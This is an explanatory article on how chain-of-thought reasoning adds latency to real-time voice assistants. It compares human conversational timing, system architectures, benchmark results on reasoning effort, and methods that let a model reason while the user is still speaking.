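# The latency cost of chain-of-thought reasoning in real-time voice assistants

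## Conversational timing and how voice assistants produce speech

A voice assistant is a program that answers spoken questions aloud. Most of today's assistants use a large language model, a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. These models solve hard problems more reliably if they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before or alongside the answer. The tokens in these steps are called reasoning tokens, and the user of a voice assistant does not hear them. A telephone caller therefore hears silence while the model works, without the progress indicator that a screen can show.

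The latency cost of reasoning is the delay that reasoning tokens, which the user never hears, add to a conversation. It grows with the number of these tokens and shrinks with generation speed, the number of tokens the model produces per second. Whether a given delay does harm depends on how quickly people expect a reply and how much of that time the rest of the system has already used.

### Gaps between human speakers

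People answer each other quickly. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers and colleagues, 2009) timed replies to yes-or-no questions in ten languages. The mean gap was 208 milliseconds, according to the summary in *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, with Japanese speakers fastest at 7 ms and Danish speakers slowest at 469 ms. The timings counted nods and audible intakes of breath as the start of a reply, some of which a telephone caller would miss. But *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) reviews audio recordings with a similar pattern. The most common gap is about 200 ms, and between 70 and 82 percent of all changes of speaker take less than half a second. In an older set of sixteen telephone calls between American friends, the average gap was longer, at 345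 to 456 ms.

Planning an utterance takes longer than any of these gaps. In laboratory tests, a person needs about 600 ms to start naming a picture: 175 ms to settle on the concept, 75 ms to find the word, and 350 ms to retrieve its sounds and prepare to say them. Starting a sentence that describes a simple scene takes about 1,500 ms. A speaker who started planning only when the other person stopped could not reply within 200 ms, so Levinson and Torreira conclude that people plan while they listen and hold the prepared words until they detect that the turn is ending.

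Experiments support this, with limits. Meyer (2023), in *Timing in Conversation*, describes a quiz in which the decisive clue ("007", for James Bond) came either early or late in the question. Participants answered about 300 ms sooner when it came early, but they still took 650 ms on average, probably because they had not finished preparing. In another experiment, speakers put off planning until their partner had almost finished, although they could have started much sooner. *Ultrasound measurements of interactive turn-taking in question-answer sequences* points out that a large share of the fast transitions in recorded conversation lead into a brief acknowledgement or a turn that opens with a filler, a short utterance such as "well" that holds the floor without answering. The figure of 200 ms therefore describes how soon people make a sound, and a considered answer to a hard question can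 take much longer.

Long gaps also carry meaning. Levinson and Torreira report that gaps of 700 ms or more tend to precede refusals and other unwelcome replies, and that listeners infer such a reply from the silence. In one of their examples, a caller asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, hears nothing for two seconds, and says "probably not" himself. Users may well interpret an assistant's silence in the same way.

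### Three designs, turn-based and full-duplex

The cascaded system, the oldest design now in use, chains three programs. A speech recogniser turns the user's audio into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. The first version of ChatGPT's voice feature worked this way, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Developers can inspect and replace each stage, but the delays add up, and the transcript loses tone of voice and pacing.

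A spoken language model, such as ChatGPT's later Advanced Voice Mode, replaces the chain with a single trained network that takes speech in and produces speech out. Many such models still write text as they speak. *TurnGuide* (2025) describes one that produces five text tokens and then the five matching speech tokens. In a model like this, text, speech and any reasoning tokens all share the number of tokens the model can generate per second.

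The thinker-talker design lies between these two. One component produces text and a second, connected component turns it into speech. *One model talks another one thinks* gives Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni as an example. Because the thinker works in text, it can in principle write reasoning tokens that the talker never voices, and the same is true of the language model in a cascade.

A separate choice is whether the system works in turns. A turn-based assistant waits until a small program, the turn detector, predicts that the user has finished. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that the language model cannot start until then, so a late prediction makes the assistant sluggish, while an early one cuts the user off. A full-duplex assistant can listen and speak at the same time. GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, is a full-duplex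 voice model that passes hard questions to a separate reasoning model. A cascade can be full-duplex too. *Voice-Light* (Braun, 2026) describes one that keeps the microphone open during playback and can pause or resume its own speech.

Full-duplex operation seems to help most with the slowest replies. Agora, a vendor of real-time audio technology, timed ChatGPT's voice modes from the end of the user's speech to the first audible reply. GPT-Live's median was only 205 ms shorter than Advanced Voice Mode's. But the 90th percentile for Advanced Voice Mode was 2,318 ms, nearly double its median, while GPT-Live's was 104 ms above its median. These figures come from the company's own test of ordinary replies. A model that must write a long chain of thought before answering still needs time to write it.

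### One turn, stage by stage

The latency budget is the time a system may take between the end of the user's speech and the start of its own. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful measurements of where that time goes. Its test program called GPT-Live and two cascades built with the open-source frameworks Pipecat and LiveKit. The program played recorded lines from a truck operator haggling over freight rates and timed the replies at the listener's end.

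The assistant must first decide whether the user has finished speaking. The system in *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) waits for 700 ms of silence. LiveKit's detector usually took 578 ms, but in 31 percent of replies it predicted that the caller would continue and waited its maximum of 2.5 seconds. Braun measured a median wait of 502 ms. Shortening the wait risks interrupting the user. When Braun compared detectors on 1,673 silences from real conversations, the two that performed best waited about 655 ms on average. However, the speaker continued after only 37 of those silences, too few for a firm estimate of how often each detector interrupts.

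The next stage is processing the input. In the two cascades, the recogniser delivered its final transcript 231 to 237 ms after the end of speech. In nearly every reply, it finished while the turn detector was still waiting, so it added nothing to the delay.

The language model then reads the conversation so far and generates its first tokens. This took 680 to 687 ms with gpt-4.1-mini, the OpenAI model behind both cascades, and 336 ms with the small open model that Braun used. Neither model reasons before it answers. *AVTR-1* (2026), a paper on talking avatars, allots 650 ms to this stage in its reference budget, and *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) sets a target of 500 ms.

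*Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* reports that a commercial synthesiser takes another 219 to 236 ms to produce the first audio. Braun's system takes 444 ms. These times may leave out an earlier wait, because some systems hold back the text until the language model has completed a sentence.

The last component is network transport. *AVTR-1* allows 12 ms for the network on each side of the exchange. Braun measured 95 ms from the server to the user's browser. In the freight calls, transport in both directions took a total of about 188 ms for Pipecat, which ran on the same computer as the test program, and 637 ms for LiveKit, whose audio travelled through a cloud server.

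Adding up the medians would overstate the total because the stages overlap. Braun's system also drafts a reply before it is certain that the user has finished, and discards the draft if the user continues. Its median time from the end of speech to the first audio leaving the server was 758 ms over 36 turns, all spoken by one operator. The three freight agents were slower, with medians between 1,807 and 2,145 ms for replies that did not require an outside tool.

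A budget of 500 ms would match the pace of most human turn changes. The table below compares this budget with the lowest and highest times that *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* gives for the stages around the language model, plus the network allowance from *AVTR-1*.

| Stage | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the end of the turn and recognising speech | 150 ms | 300 ms |
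| Synthesising the first audio | 100 ms | 200 ms |
| Network, both directions | 24 ms | 24 ms |
| Left for the language model | 226 ms | 24 ms over budget |

Even the low estimates leave less time than the quickest language model above needed for its first word. *SHANKS* (Chiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with seven billion parameters generates about 320 tokens in four seconds, or 80 per second, on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that speed, 226 ms is enough for 18 tokens, roughly a dozen words, if reading the question takes no time. A chain of thought of 400 tokens would take five seconds. Hardware ten times as fast would cut that to half a second, which is still the entire budget. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* works to a looser limit of about one second, but the first token takes half of that.

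### Three measures of delay

Three measures describe the delay a user experiences. Time to first audio runs from the end of the user's turn to the first sound of the reply. Silence time is the total time in a turn that the user waits in silence, including pauses after the reply has begun. Time to answer also starts at the end of the user's turn, but runs until the user hears the substantive answer, not just a filler or an acknowledgement.

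Suppose a user asks whether there is still time to catch the last ferry, and the assistant needs about five seconds to work it out:

| Seconds after the user stops | What the user hears |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | Nothing |
| 0.4 to 1.2 | "Let me check." |
| 1.2 to 5.2 | Nothing |
| From 5.2 | The answer |

Time to first audio is 0.4 seconds, close to human pace. Silence time is 4.4 seconds, and time to answer is 5.2 seconds. An assistant that answered after two seconds of silence would have a time to first audio five times as long, but its user would have the answer more than three seconds sooner.

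The freight calls are a milder case. GPT-Live made its first sound 471 ms before Pipecat at the median, often with a filler such as "let me check". The gap was only 171 ms at the start of what Popoca Moran and colleagues count as the content response, and they could not distinguish that gap from zero. What they count as content can still come before the answer, because they exclude brief sounds and acknowledgements but not every stalling sentence. In 65 percent of the replies that needed a result from its pricing or compensation tool, GPT-Live was already talking when the result arrived.

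Latency figures from different papers cannot be ranked together, even when they carry the same label, partly because the papers start and stop timing at different points. The latencies that Pipecat and LiveKit report for themselves differed by 46 ms, but the difference at the listener's end was 474 ms, because neither framework counts the time the audio spends in transit. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) defines turn-taking latency as how quickly the agent starts its reply after the user finishes, and OpenAI's published value for GPT-Live is 0.798 seconds. Popoca Moran and colleagues measured a median wait of 2,445 ms. Both numbers can be right, because the reply began after 800 ms by the model's own timestamps, and about another 1,367 ms passed in the network and inside OpenAI's service.

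Some published latencies are calculations. The 0.69 seconds in *TurnGuide* is the sum of 0.01 seconds for encoding a fragment of speech, 0.3 for the language model and 0.38 for producing sound, and it excludes network time. Latency also depends on the hardware and how programs share it. When Braun ran the synthesiser on the same graphics processor as the speech recogniser, the synthesiser's time to first audio rose from about 350 ms to between 459 and 486 ms. Reliable comparisons are between two versions of a system on the same equipment, timed between the same two points.

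### How people react to longer waits

Few controlled studies have used live voice assistants. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had 54 people, mostly young adults at a university, run errands in virtual reality by talking to nine animated characters. The characters replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. When nothing filled the wait, each increase in delay lowered the ratings of response speed. Participants also found the characters less engaging and less competent at 6.5 seconds than at 1.5, and were less willing to talk to them again. Of the 54 participants, 31 chose a character with a 1.5-second delay as their favourite, and 33 chose one with a 6.5-second delay as their least favourite.

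Maslych and colleagues conclude that delays above four seconds degrade the experience. That threshold is approximate because the experiment compared only three delays. The experiment also cannot show whether users would notice an improvement from 1.5 seconds to half a second, a range that much engineering work targets. Earlier work cited in *Behavioral and Symbolic Fillers as Delay Mitigation for Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) puts the preferred response time for animated agents at around one second, which is slower than the human norm.

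A larger experiment suggests the opposite. According to Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better*, 240 people used an AI assistant that answered after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and those who waited longer rated it more favourably, apparently because they interpreted the pause as deliberation. The experiment used a chat interface, where a pause does not interrupt a conversation, so the result may not apply to speech. In both experiments the delay was artificial, and the slower answers were no better than the fast ones. Neither experiment tested how long people would wait for a more accurate answer, which chain-of-thought reasoning may provide.

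## Completing the reasoning before the first word

The simplest way to give a voice assistant a chain of thought is to let the model finish reasoning before it speaks. Reasoning models already do this in text, generating their reasoning tokens before the answer. The voice version, think-before-speaking, needs no new architecture, and the model can correct a mistake in its reasoning before the user hears anything. The drawback is that the user has to wait for the reasoning to finish, a delay the other methods are designed to shorten or hide.

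### Tokens divided by speed

If the chain of thought contains R reasoning tokens and the model generates v tokens per second, think-before-speaking adds a delay, in seconds, of

delay = R / v

In the earlier example, 400 reasoning tokens at 80 tokens per second take 400 / 80 = 5 seconds. This adds to the time for turn detection, speech synthesis and network transport, because the synthesiser receives no text until the reasoning ends. If no filler plays during the wait, time to first audio, silence time and time to answer each grow by five seconds.

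A faster model alone is unlikely to remove this delay. A 500 ms budget leaves 226 ms for the language model, and generating 400 tokens in that time would require about 1,770 tokens per second, 22 times the speed in the example. If the chain were also shortened to 90 tokens, 400 tokens per second would be just fast enough.

R can vary greatly from one question to the next because the model sets the length of its own reasoning, and v depends on the hardware. Yakushev, Babina and colleagues (2025), in *Asynchronous Reasoning*, warn that a model trained to reason in real time on a top-end processor may lag on a slower one.

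Measured delays vary widely. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) reports 12.82 seconds of silence on spoken maths problems for a serial baseline generating 40 tokens per second, or about 510 tokens. Yakushev and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The silence lasted 1,915 seconds, or about 32 minutes.

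Some papers use "chain of thought" for intermediate text that contains no problem-solving. In *Chain-of-Thought Training for Open E2E Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Arora, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained a spoken language model to write a transcript of the user's words and then its reply as text before producing any speech. On recorded telephone conversations, its replies were much more coherent than those of a version that went straight from speech to speech. Their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to another language model, was 28.5 instead of 302.2. These tokens also delay the first sound, but their number depends on the length of the question and the reply, not on how hard the question is.

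### Low and high effort in deployed models

Users of commercial voice models wait much less than 32 minutes. GPT-Realtime-2, which OpenAI released in May 2026, offers developers five levels of reasoning effort, from "minimal" to "xhigh". The default is "low", the second level, according to OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026). Comparing one model at two levels shows the effect of reasoning more clearly than comparing two different models.

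Most published comparisons use Big Bench Audio, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024) describes 1,000 questions, read aloud by synthetic voices, with 250 in each of four categories. Depending on the category, the model must judge whether an argument is logically valid, work out whether a series of steps and turns leads back to the start, count the fruits in a list of possessions, or decide whether someone is telling the truth given statements such as "Sal says Alexis lies". Another AI model marks the answers. Three of the categories have only two possible answers, so a model that guessed on those and got every counting question wrong would still score about 37 percent.

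The table below gives accuracy on this test and the average time to first audio. The first row comes from *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, a May 2026 article. The others come from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* as of November 2026. Two of the Gemini rows compare a standard model with a separate "thinking" version, because Google offers them under different names.

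| Model | Accuracy, lowest effort | Accuracy, high effort | First audio, lowest effort | First audio, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2, May | 71.8% | 96.6% | 1.12 s | 2.33 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2, November | 71.8% | 96.6% | 1.12 s | 1.14 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 86.8% | 95.8% | 0.97 s | 1.21 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 Mini | 62.7% | 74.7% | 0.85 s | 4.28 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio (two versions) | 68.6% | 90.7% | 0.63 s | 3.87 s |
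| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 71.3% | 96.6% | 0.96 s | 2.99 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Live (two versions) | 91.7% | 97.7% | 1.18 s | 1.35 s |

In May, high effort cut GPT-Realtime-2's error rate from 28.2 to 3.4 percent and added 1.21 seconds of delay. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live improved almost as much with about two extra seconds. At 80 tokens per second, these delays would correspond to roughly 100 and 160 reasoning tokens, although the real speeds may be quite different. Much of GPT-Realtime-2's gain comes before the high setting, since medium effort already lowers its error rate to 6.7 percent. The small GPT-Realtime-2.1 Mini improves by only 12 percentage points with an extra 3.43 seconds.

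The accuracy figures are more reliable than the timings. Artificial Analysis (2026) still gave 2.33 seconds for GPT-Realtime-2 at high effort on June 23, but two months later the company's *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) gave 1.14 seconds. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* lists changes to grading but none to timing. OpenAI may have made the model faster. Or the model may now say something brief before it finishes reasoning, which would shorten the measured time because the clock stops at the first audio of any kind. The time at high effort is now slightly shorter than at medium effort (1.22 seconds), which is hard to explain if the model always finishes reasoning before it speaks.

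Timings also depend on the test. *Built-In Conversational Interactivity* cites measurements by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab on FD-bench V1, which times turn-taking in conversation. At minimal effort, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live took 0.57 seconds on that test, compared with 0.96 seconds on Big Bench Audio, while GPT-Realtime-2 took 1.18 seconds, close to its time in the table.

A voice model can score well and still respond quickly. In May, Step-Audio R1.1 Realtime answered 97.6 percent of the Big Bench Audio questions correctly and took 1.51 seconds to produce its first audio. Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 reached 97.1 percent in 1.25 seconds. On 1,000 questions, chance alone can shift a score near 97 percent by about one point in either direction, so both models were practically as accurate as GPT-Realtime-2 at high effort. They were also about a second faster at the time, which is a more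 substantial difference. Grok Voice may owe its speed to a different method, since xAI, its developer, says that it reasons in the background with no effect on response latency. In its description of the later Grok Voice 2.0, xAI says explicitly that the models reason while speaking.

Changes in grading can move scores by similar amounts. When Gemini 3.1 Flash Live came out, The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet* reported scores of 95.9 percent at high effort and 70.5 percent at minimal effort. Both scores have since risen by less than a point, probably because Artificial Analysis changed its grader in May 2026 to recognise correct answers in long-winded replies.

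By November 2026, Big Bench Audio had become too easy to separate the leading models. Of the 43 models and settings with a score, 14 were at 95 percent or above. Ming-3.0-audio-flash led with 99.8 percent and a time to first audio of 1.12 seconds. StepAudio 3 Realtime scored 99.7 percent but took 8.83 seconds, while Phonic 1.1 scored 99.5 percent in 0.80 seconds. The newest models also score higher at their lowest setting, so reasoning can improve their scores less. Gemini 3.8 Live scores 91.7 percent, and its extended-thinking version scores six points higher. The gain from reasoning for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live was 25 points.

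### Voice and text on harder problems

Reasoning can make more difference on harder tests. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces VERA, a benchmark of 2,931 spoken questions adapted from five text benchmarks. The questions cover competition mathematics, graduate-level science, web research, long documents and factual recall. The paper compares twelve voice systems with text models. The maths problems take an average of 44 seconds to read aloud. Few people would put such problems to a voice assistant, but these problems show what happens when a question cannot be answered quickly.

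| System | Maths | Average of five areas | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime, voice | 6.1% | 11.3% | 2.69 s |
| GPT-4o, text | 10.4% | 16.5% | 1.04 s |
| GPT-5 at low effort, text | 74.8% | 51.7% | 4.54 s |
| GPT-5 at high effort, text | 63.5% | 54.0% | 35.9 s |
| LiveAnswer, voice | 59.1% | 27.0% | 10.5 s |

In the main comparison, GPT-realtime, OpenAI's voice model of the time, scored 6.1 percent in maths, while GPT-5 scored 74.8 percent. No voice system that responded within 1.5 seconds scored above 11 percent overall. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to a conflict between speech and reasoning. They argue that a text model can draft and revise, whereas a voice model must commit to a line of reasoning almost at once and cannot take back what it has said. They also found that voice models such as GPT-realtime tended to finish their answers fluently even when the answers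 were wrong.

GPT-4o's results suggest a simpler explanation for most of the gap, which is whether a model reasons before it answers. GPT-4o is a text model that does not, and it scored only four points higher than GPT-realtime in maths and five points higher overall, even though it could search the web. The large difference is between GPT-4o and GPT-5, both text models. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect of speech because the commercial systems they compared differ in many ways.

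They also conclude that giving a voice model more time to reason brings negligible gains. Their main evidence comes from Audio Flamingo 3, an open model with an optional thinking mode. Turning that mode on raised its time to first response from 2.40 to 15.14 seconds, while its average accuracy went from 1.7 to 1.5 percent. However, the model solved none of the maths problems in either mode, so it was probably too weak at these tasks for extra reasoning to help. GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live do improve on Big Bench Audio with more reasoning, so the conclusion does not hold for voice models in general.

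Lin and colleagues built LiveAnswer to separate reasoning from speaking. GPT-5 reasons in text, and a faster model, Llama 3.3, turns the results into speech. This recovered most of the accuracy in maths, but LiveAnswer still scored 15.7 points below GPT-5 at low effort. Lin and colleagues blame the narrating model, which introduced contradictions and lost exact wording. On the long-document questions, which require an exact match, LiveAnswer scored 0.2 percent. Speech recognition took 9.68 of the 10.5 seconds before the first response, so a faster recogniser could remove much of that wait. Completing the reasoning and the speech took another 63 seconds.

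More recent measurements use tasks closer to what voice assistants do in practice. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) had voice agents handle 278 simulated customer-service calls, such as returning a purchase or changing a flight. An agent passes if the company's database is correct at the end. GPT-5, reasoning in text, completed 85 percent of the tasks. Three voice models from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed 31 to 51 percent with clean audio, and 26 to 38 percent with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. Ray and colleagues note that with clean audio the voice agents had nearly caught up with text models that do not reason. This supports the view that the lack of reasoning accounts for much of the difference, although noise and accents add to it.

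More reasoning effort helps on these calls too. When Artificial Analysis ran τ-Voice, GPT-Realtime-2 rose from 30.8 percent at minimal effort to 39.8 at high, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live from 26.2 to 37.7. The gains are smaller than on Big Bench Audio, perhaps because an agent can also fail by mishearing a name or mishandling an interruption. By November 2026, Artificial Analysis had moved to a new version of the test, whose scores are not comparable with the old ones. On that leaderboard, Phonic 1.1 scored 82.8 percent and GPT-Live, which uses a separate reasoning model, scored 74.5. The gap between voice and text has probably narrowed a good deal since March, but these figures cannot show by how much.

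Accuracy and pleasant conversation remain hard to combine. *DuplexWorld* (2026) cites another benchmark, EVA-Bench, on which no system did well at both.

### Questions that need no reasoning

On easier questions, reasoning before speaking can delay the answer without improving it. Yakushev and colleagues planned to test their method on established speech benchmarks, but found that modern reasoning models solved even the harder tasks with at least 95 percent accuracy when thinking was switched off. They therefore used more difficult problems, mostly from text benchmarks.

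Their results show that the benefit depends on the model as well as the question. On spoken maths problems that take several steps, a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters scored 80 percent without thinking and 81 percent with it, while its silence time rose from 0.8 to 227 seconds. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters improved from 57 to 70 percent on the same problems, with a similar increase in silence time. With thinking, Qwen3-32B improved from 20 to 53 percent on the AIME problems and from 37 to 71 percent on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Reasoning therefore seems to help most on problems that a model cannot solve directly but can work through in steps. The four-billion-parameter model could already solve most of the spoken maths problems without it, and Audio Flamingo 3 could not use it effectively on VERA.

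More reasoning can coincide with worse results. On VERA, GPT-5 took eight times as long to respond at high reasoning effort as at low effort. Its average score rose by 2.3 points, but its maths score fell by 11 points. The maths score covers only 115 problems, so some of that fall may be due to chance.

The 95 percent accuracy without thinking seems to conflict with Big Bench Audio, where GPT-Realtime-2 scored only 71.8 percent at minimal effort. The explanation may be that a text model can still write out its working in its answer when its separate thinking phase is off, while a voice model that answers briefly cannot. The first Big Bench Audio results, from 2024, fit this explanation. GPT-4o scored 92 percent with text input and output, but its speech-to-speech version scored 66 percent. With text input and spoken output, accuracy was 74 percent. A cascade in which GPT-4o wrote the answer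 and a synthesiser read it aloud lost very little accuracy, so converting a finished answer to speech does not explain the lower scores.

Many everyday requests need little reasoning. In Artificial Analysis' Speech Agent Arena, paid participants carry out the same task with two unnamed voice models and choose the one they prefer. They might ask about a swimming pool's opening hours, or order two pizzas and a side for under $45. In November 2026, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live had a higher preference rating at minimal reasoning effort than at high effort (1,092 against 1,063) and completed slightly more of its tasks (74.6 against 71.8 percent). GPT-Realtime-2 also had a higher preference rating at minimal effort (925 against 908), but it completed more of its tasks at high effort (89.8 against 84.7 percent).

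These differences in preference are within the margin of error, which can be as large as 75 points in either direction. On simple tasks, people did not clearly favour the setting that reasons more, but this does not show that they dislike reasoning. Across all models, Artificial Analysis found that preference generally rises as time to first audio falls. This suggests that people prefer faster responses, but fast models may also sound more natural, and participants were not asked to trade speed against accuracy.

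### Fewer reasoning tokens, or none

The most widely available remedy is a setting for reasoning effort. A developer might choose minimal effort for a phone line that gives out opening hours and high effort for one that handles billing disputes. The same choice exists in cascaded systems, where the language model works in text. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* recommends lower thinking levels for latency-sensitive tasks. Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* presents the choice as two products, Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking.

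On hard problems, a model set to low reasoning effort can still be far too slow for conversation. In tests by Yakushev and colleagues, switching the open model GPT-OSS-120B from normal to low effort cut its silence on AIME problems from 327 seconds to 91, but accuracy fell from 77 to 51 percent. On ZebraLogic, the same change cut the silence only from 269 seconds to 248, and accuracy fell from 81 to 48 percent.

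Researchers have also tried to shorten the chain of thought itself. *AURAL* (2026) presents a speech model that replaces written reasoning with latent reasoning, in which the intermediate steps are internal numerical states rather than words. The model predicts several of these states at once, so it takes fewer steps in sequence. Avoiding written reasoning matters particularly for speech because describing someone's tone of voice in words takes many tokens. Training began with 683,000 spoken examples paired with concise written reasoning. A second stage rewarded short reasoning that led to good answers, and the trained model takes more steps on harder questions. According to *AURAL*, earlier latent methods often gave worse answers than a written chain of thought.

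Early stopping keeps the written chain but ends it once further reasoning seems unnecessary. Yakushev and colleagues use one such method, DEER, as a baseline. DEER requires no additional training, so a developer can add it to an existing model. At 80 tokens per second, stopping a 400-token chain after 240 tokens cuts the delay from five seconds to three. The risk is that the chain ends just before the step that would have exposed a mistake.

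A router decides in advance whether a question needs reasoning. ThinkSwitcher, another baseline in *Asynchronous Reasoning*, chooses between a model's thinking and non-thinking modes. Yakushev and colleagues trained it on a set of maths problems. Routing lowers the average delay, but users who ask hard questions wait just as long. If one question in five needs the 400-token chain from the example, the average added delay falls from five seconds to one. The router can also misclassify a hard question as easy. The user then gets a quick answer that is more likely to be wrong, and has no way of knowing that the model skipped the reasoning.

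Faster hardware raises v and shortens the wait for every question without reducing accuracy. But it does not limit R, so a chain of 5,000 tokens would still take five seconds at 1,000 tokens per second. The choice of model can matter at least as much as the hardware. On the AIME problems, GPT-OSS-120B was more accurate than Qwen3-32B and almost six times as fast, though Yakushev and colleagues ran the two on different processors, which accounts for some of the difference in speed.

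A long silent wait also gives the user time to interrupt. Vercel, which offers developers access to GPT-Realtime-2, says the model discards its chain of thought and starts a new turn if a caller interrupts while it is thinking. Someone who says "hello?" after four seconds of silence may have to wait through the reasoning again.

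## Reasoning while the user is still speaking

A think-before-speaking model waits until the user finishes a question before it starts reasoning. People plan their replies while the other person is still talking, and a voice model can also start its chain of thought before the question ends. Reasoning that it finishes before the user stops talking adds no delay. However, the model needs to hear enough of the request to reason about it, and the rest of the sentence can still change what the request means.

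### How much delay listening can hide

The usable listening time, L, runs from the moment the request is clear enough to reason about to the moment the user stops. For R reasoning tokens at v tokens per second, the delay that remains is

remaining delay = max(0, R / v − L)

The result cannot fall below zero, because a model that finishes early still has to wait for the user.

In the running example, the 400-token chain takes five seconds. Suppose a caller spends 12 seconds describing a billing problem. If her request becomes clear after nine seconds, L is three seconds and she waits two seconds after she stops speaking. If it becomes clear after seven seconds or sooner, the reasoning adds no delay. If it becomes clear only with her last word, L is zero and she waits the full five seconds, however long she has been talking.

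The turn detector's wait, often half a second or more, can also count towards L, since the model can keep reasoning until the detector decides the turn is over. Even so, the formula gives a best case, because it assumes that early reasoning is as good as later reasoning and that the model never has to start again.

### Thinking in four-second chunks

SHANKS, the method that Chiang and colleagues developed, divides the user's speech into four-second chunks and doesn't try to detect when a request becomes clear. After four seconds, the model receives the first chunk and writes reasoning while the user speaks the next. After eight seconds, the system cuts the reasoning off, even mid-sentence, and gives the model the second chunk. The model then reasons again, with access to all the earlier speech and reasoning. The model can generate about 320 tokens in each round. When the user stops, the model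 receives the remaining speech, writes a final chunk of reasoning and replies.

The reasoning therefore lags at least four seconds behind the user, and the model always has some left to do when the user stops speaking. Chiang and colleagues trained two versions, a cascade and a spoken one that uses the thinker-talker model Qwen2.5-Omni.

In the first test, the model acted as a maths tutor. A synthetic voice read out a school maths problem from the GSM8K dataset, then a worked solution. Each recording lasted about 49 seconds. The model could interrupt by ending a chunk of reasoning with a special token. The spoken version interrupted 84.8 percent of the 1,140 wrong solutions, compared with 13.8 percent for a model that made the decision without reasoning. GPT-4o judged 63.9 percent of these interruptions valid, compared with 26.8 percent for the other model.

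But SHANKS also interrupted 30.6 percent of the 1,280 correct solutions, and the judge rejected most of those interruptions. Three-second chunks reduced the average time between the first mistake and the interruption from 5.1 to 1.6 seconds, but raised the share of correct solutions interrupted to 41.1 percent. In one recording, the model had already worked out the answer by the time the user finished stating the problem, which is what an assistant needs to do to reply without delay.

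The second test measured this more directly. The model handled 500 spoken travel requests, which lasted about 19 seconds each and required an average of five calls to outside tools, such as a flight search. Once the user has named the destination and date, the model can search for flights while the user goes on to ask about car rental.

| System | Correct calls before the user finished | All correct calls | Requests with every call correct | Tokens after the user finished |
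|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for the full request | 0% | 86.5% | 63.2% | 313 |
| SHANKS, spoken | 56.9% | 71.3% | 35.2% | 54 |
| SHANKS, cascade | 63.9% | 69.3% | 34.9% | 153 |
| SHANKS, then the waiting model | 57.3% | 90.0% | 62.3% | 117 |

The spoken version made 56.9 percent of the necessary tool calls before the user finished speaking. At 80 tokens per second, the remaining work would take about 0.7 seconds, compared with 3.9 seconds for the model that waits for the user to finish. These times exclude delays from the tools, which were simulated and returned results immediately. With real travel services, calling early could save more time.

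SHANKS made every necessary call for only 35.2 percent of requests. Chiang and colleagues found that it seldom retried a failed call, whereas the waiting model often did. The token limit also cut off some calls with long arguments. They therefore kept only the successful early calls and passed them to the waiting model once the user had finished. This combination completed almost as many requests as the waiting model alone, with 117 tokens left to generate, or about 1.5 seconds. Early work seems most useful as a head start for a model that later hears the whole request.

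In *Heartbeat Thinking*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) address the truncated calls. Their system starts a new round of reasoning every half second, with up to two running at once, and lets each round finish even as new speech arrives. When the user stops speaking, a second model takes over, checks the completed rounds against the full request and discards any unfinished ones. They tested the system on human-recorded requests from the benchmark *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The user heard the substantive answer after an average of 4.39 seconds, compared with 6.90 seconds for a SHANKS-style baseline and about 8.1 seconds for the fastest cascade that waited for the user to finish.

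The baseline may understate what SHANKS can do, because it followed the half-second schedule rather than four-second chunks. Heartbeat Thinking completed 65 percent of the tasks correctly, compared with 57 percent for the baseline and 63 to 75 percent for the three cascades that waited. On a separate test of tool calls, both early-reasoning systems were more accurate than all three cascades.

### Learning when to start

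A fixed schedule does not depend on what the user has said. *LTS-VoiceAgent*, a cascaded system from January 2026, instead uses a small trigger module that filters out fragments such as "hum" and starts the reasoning once the speech carries enough meaning. In *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?*, Shih, Raj and colleagues (2025) trained a spoken language model to choose when to start reasoning.

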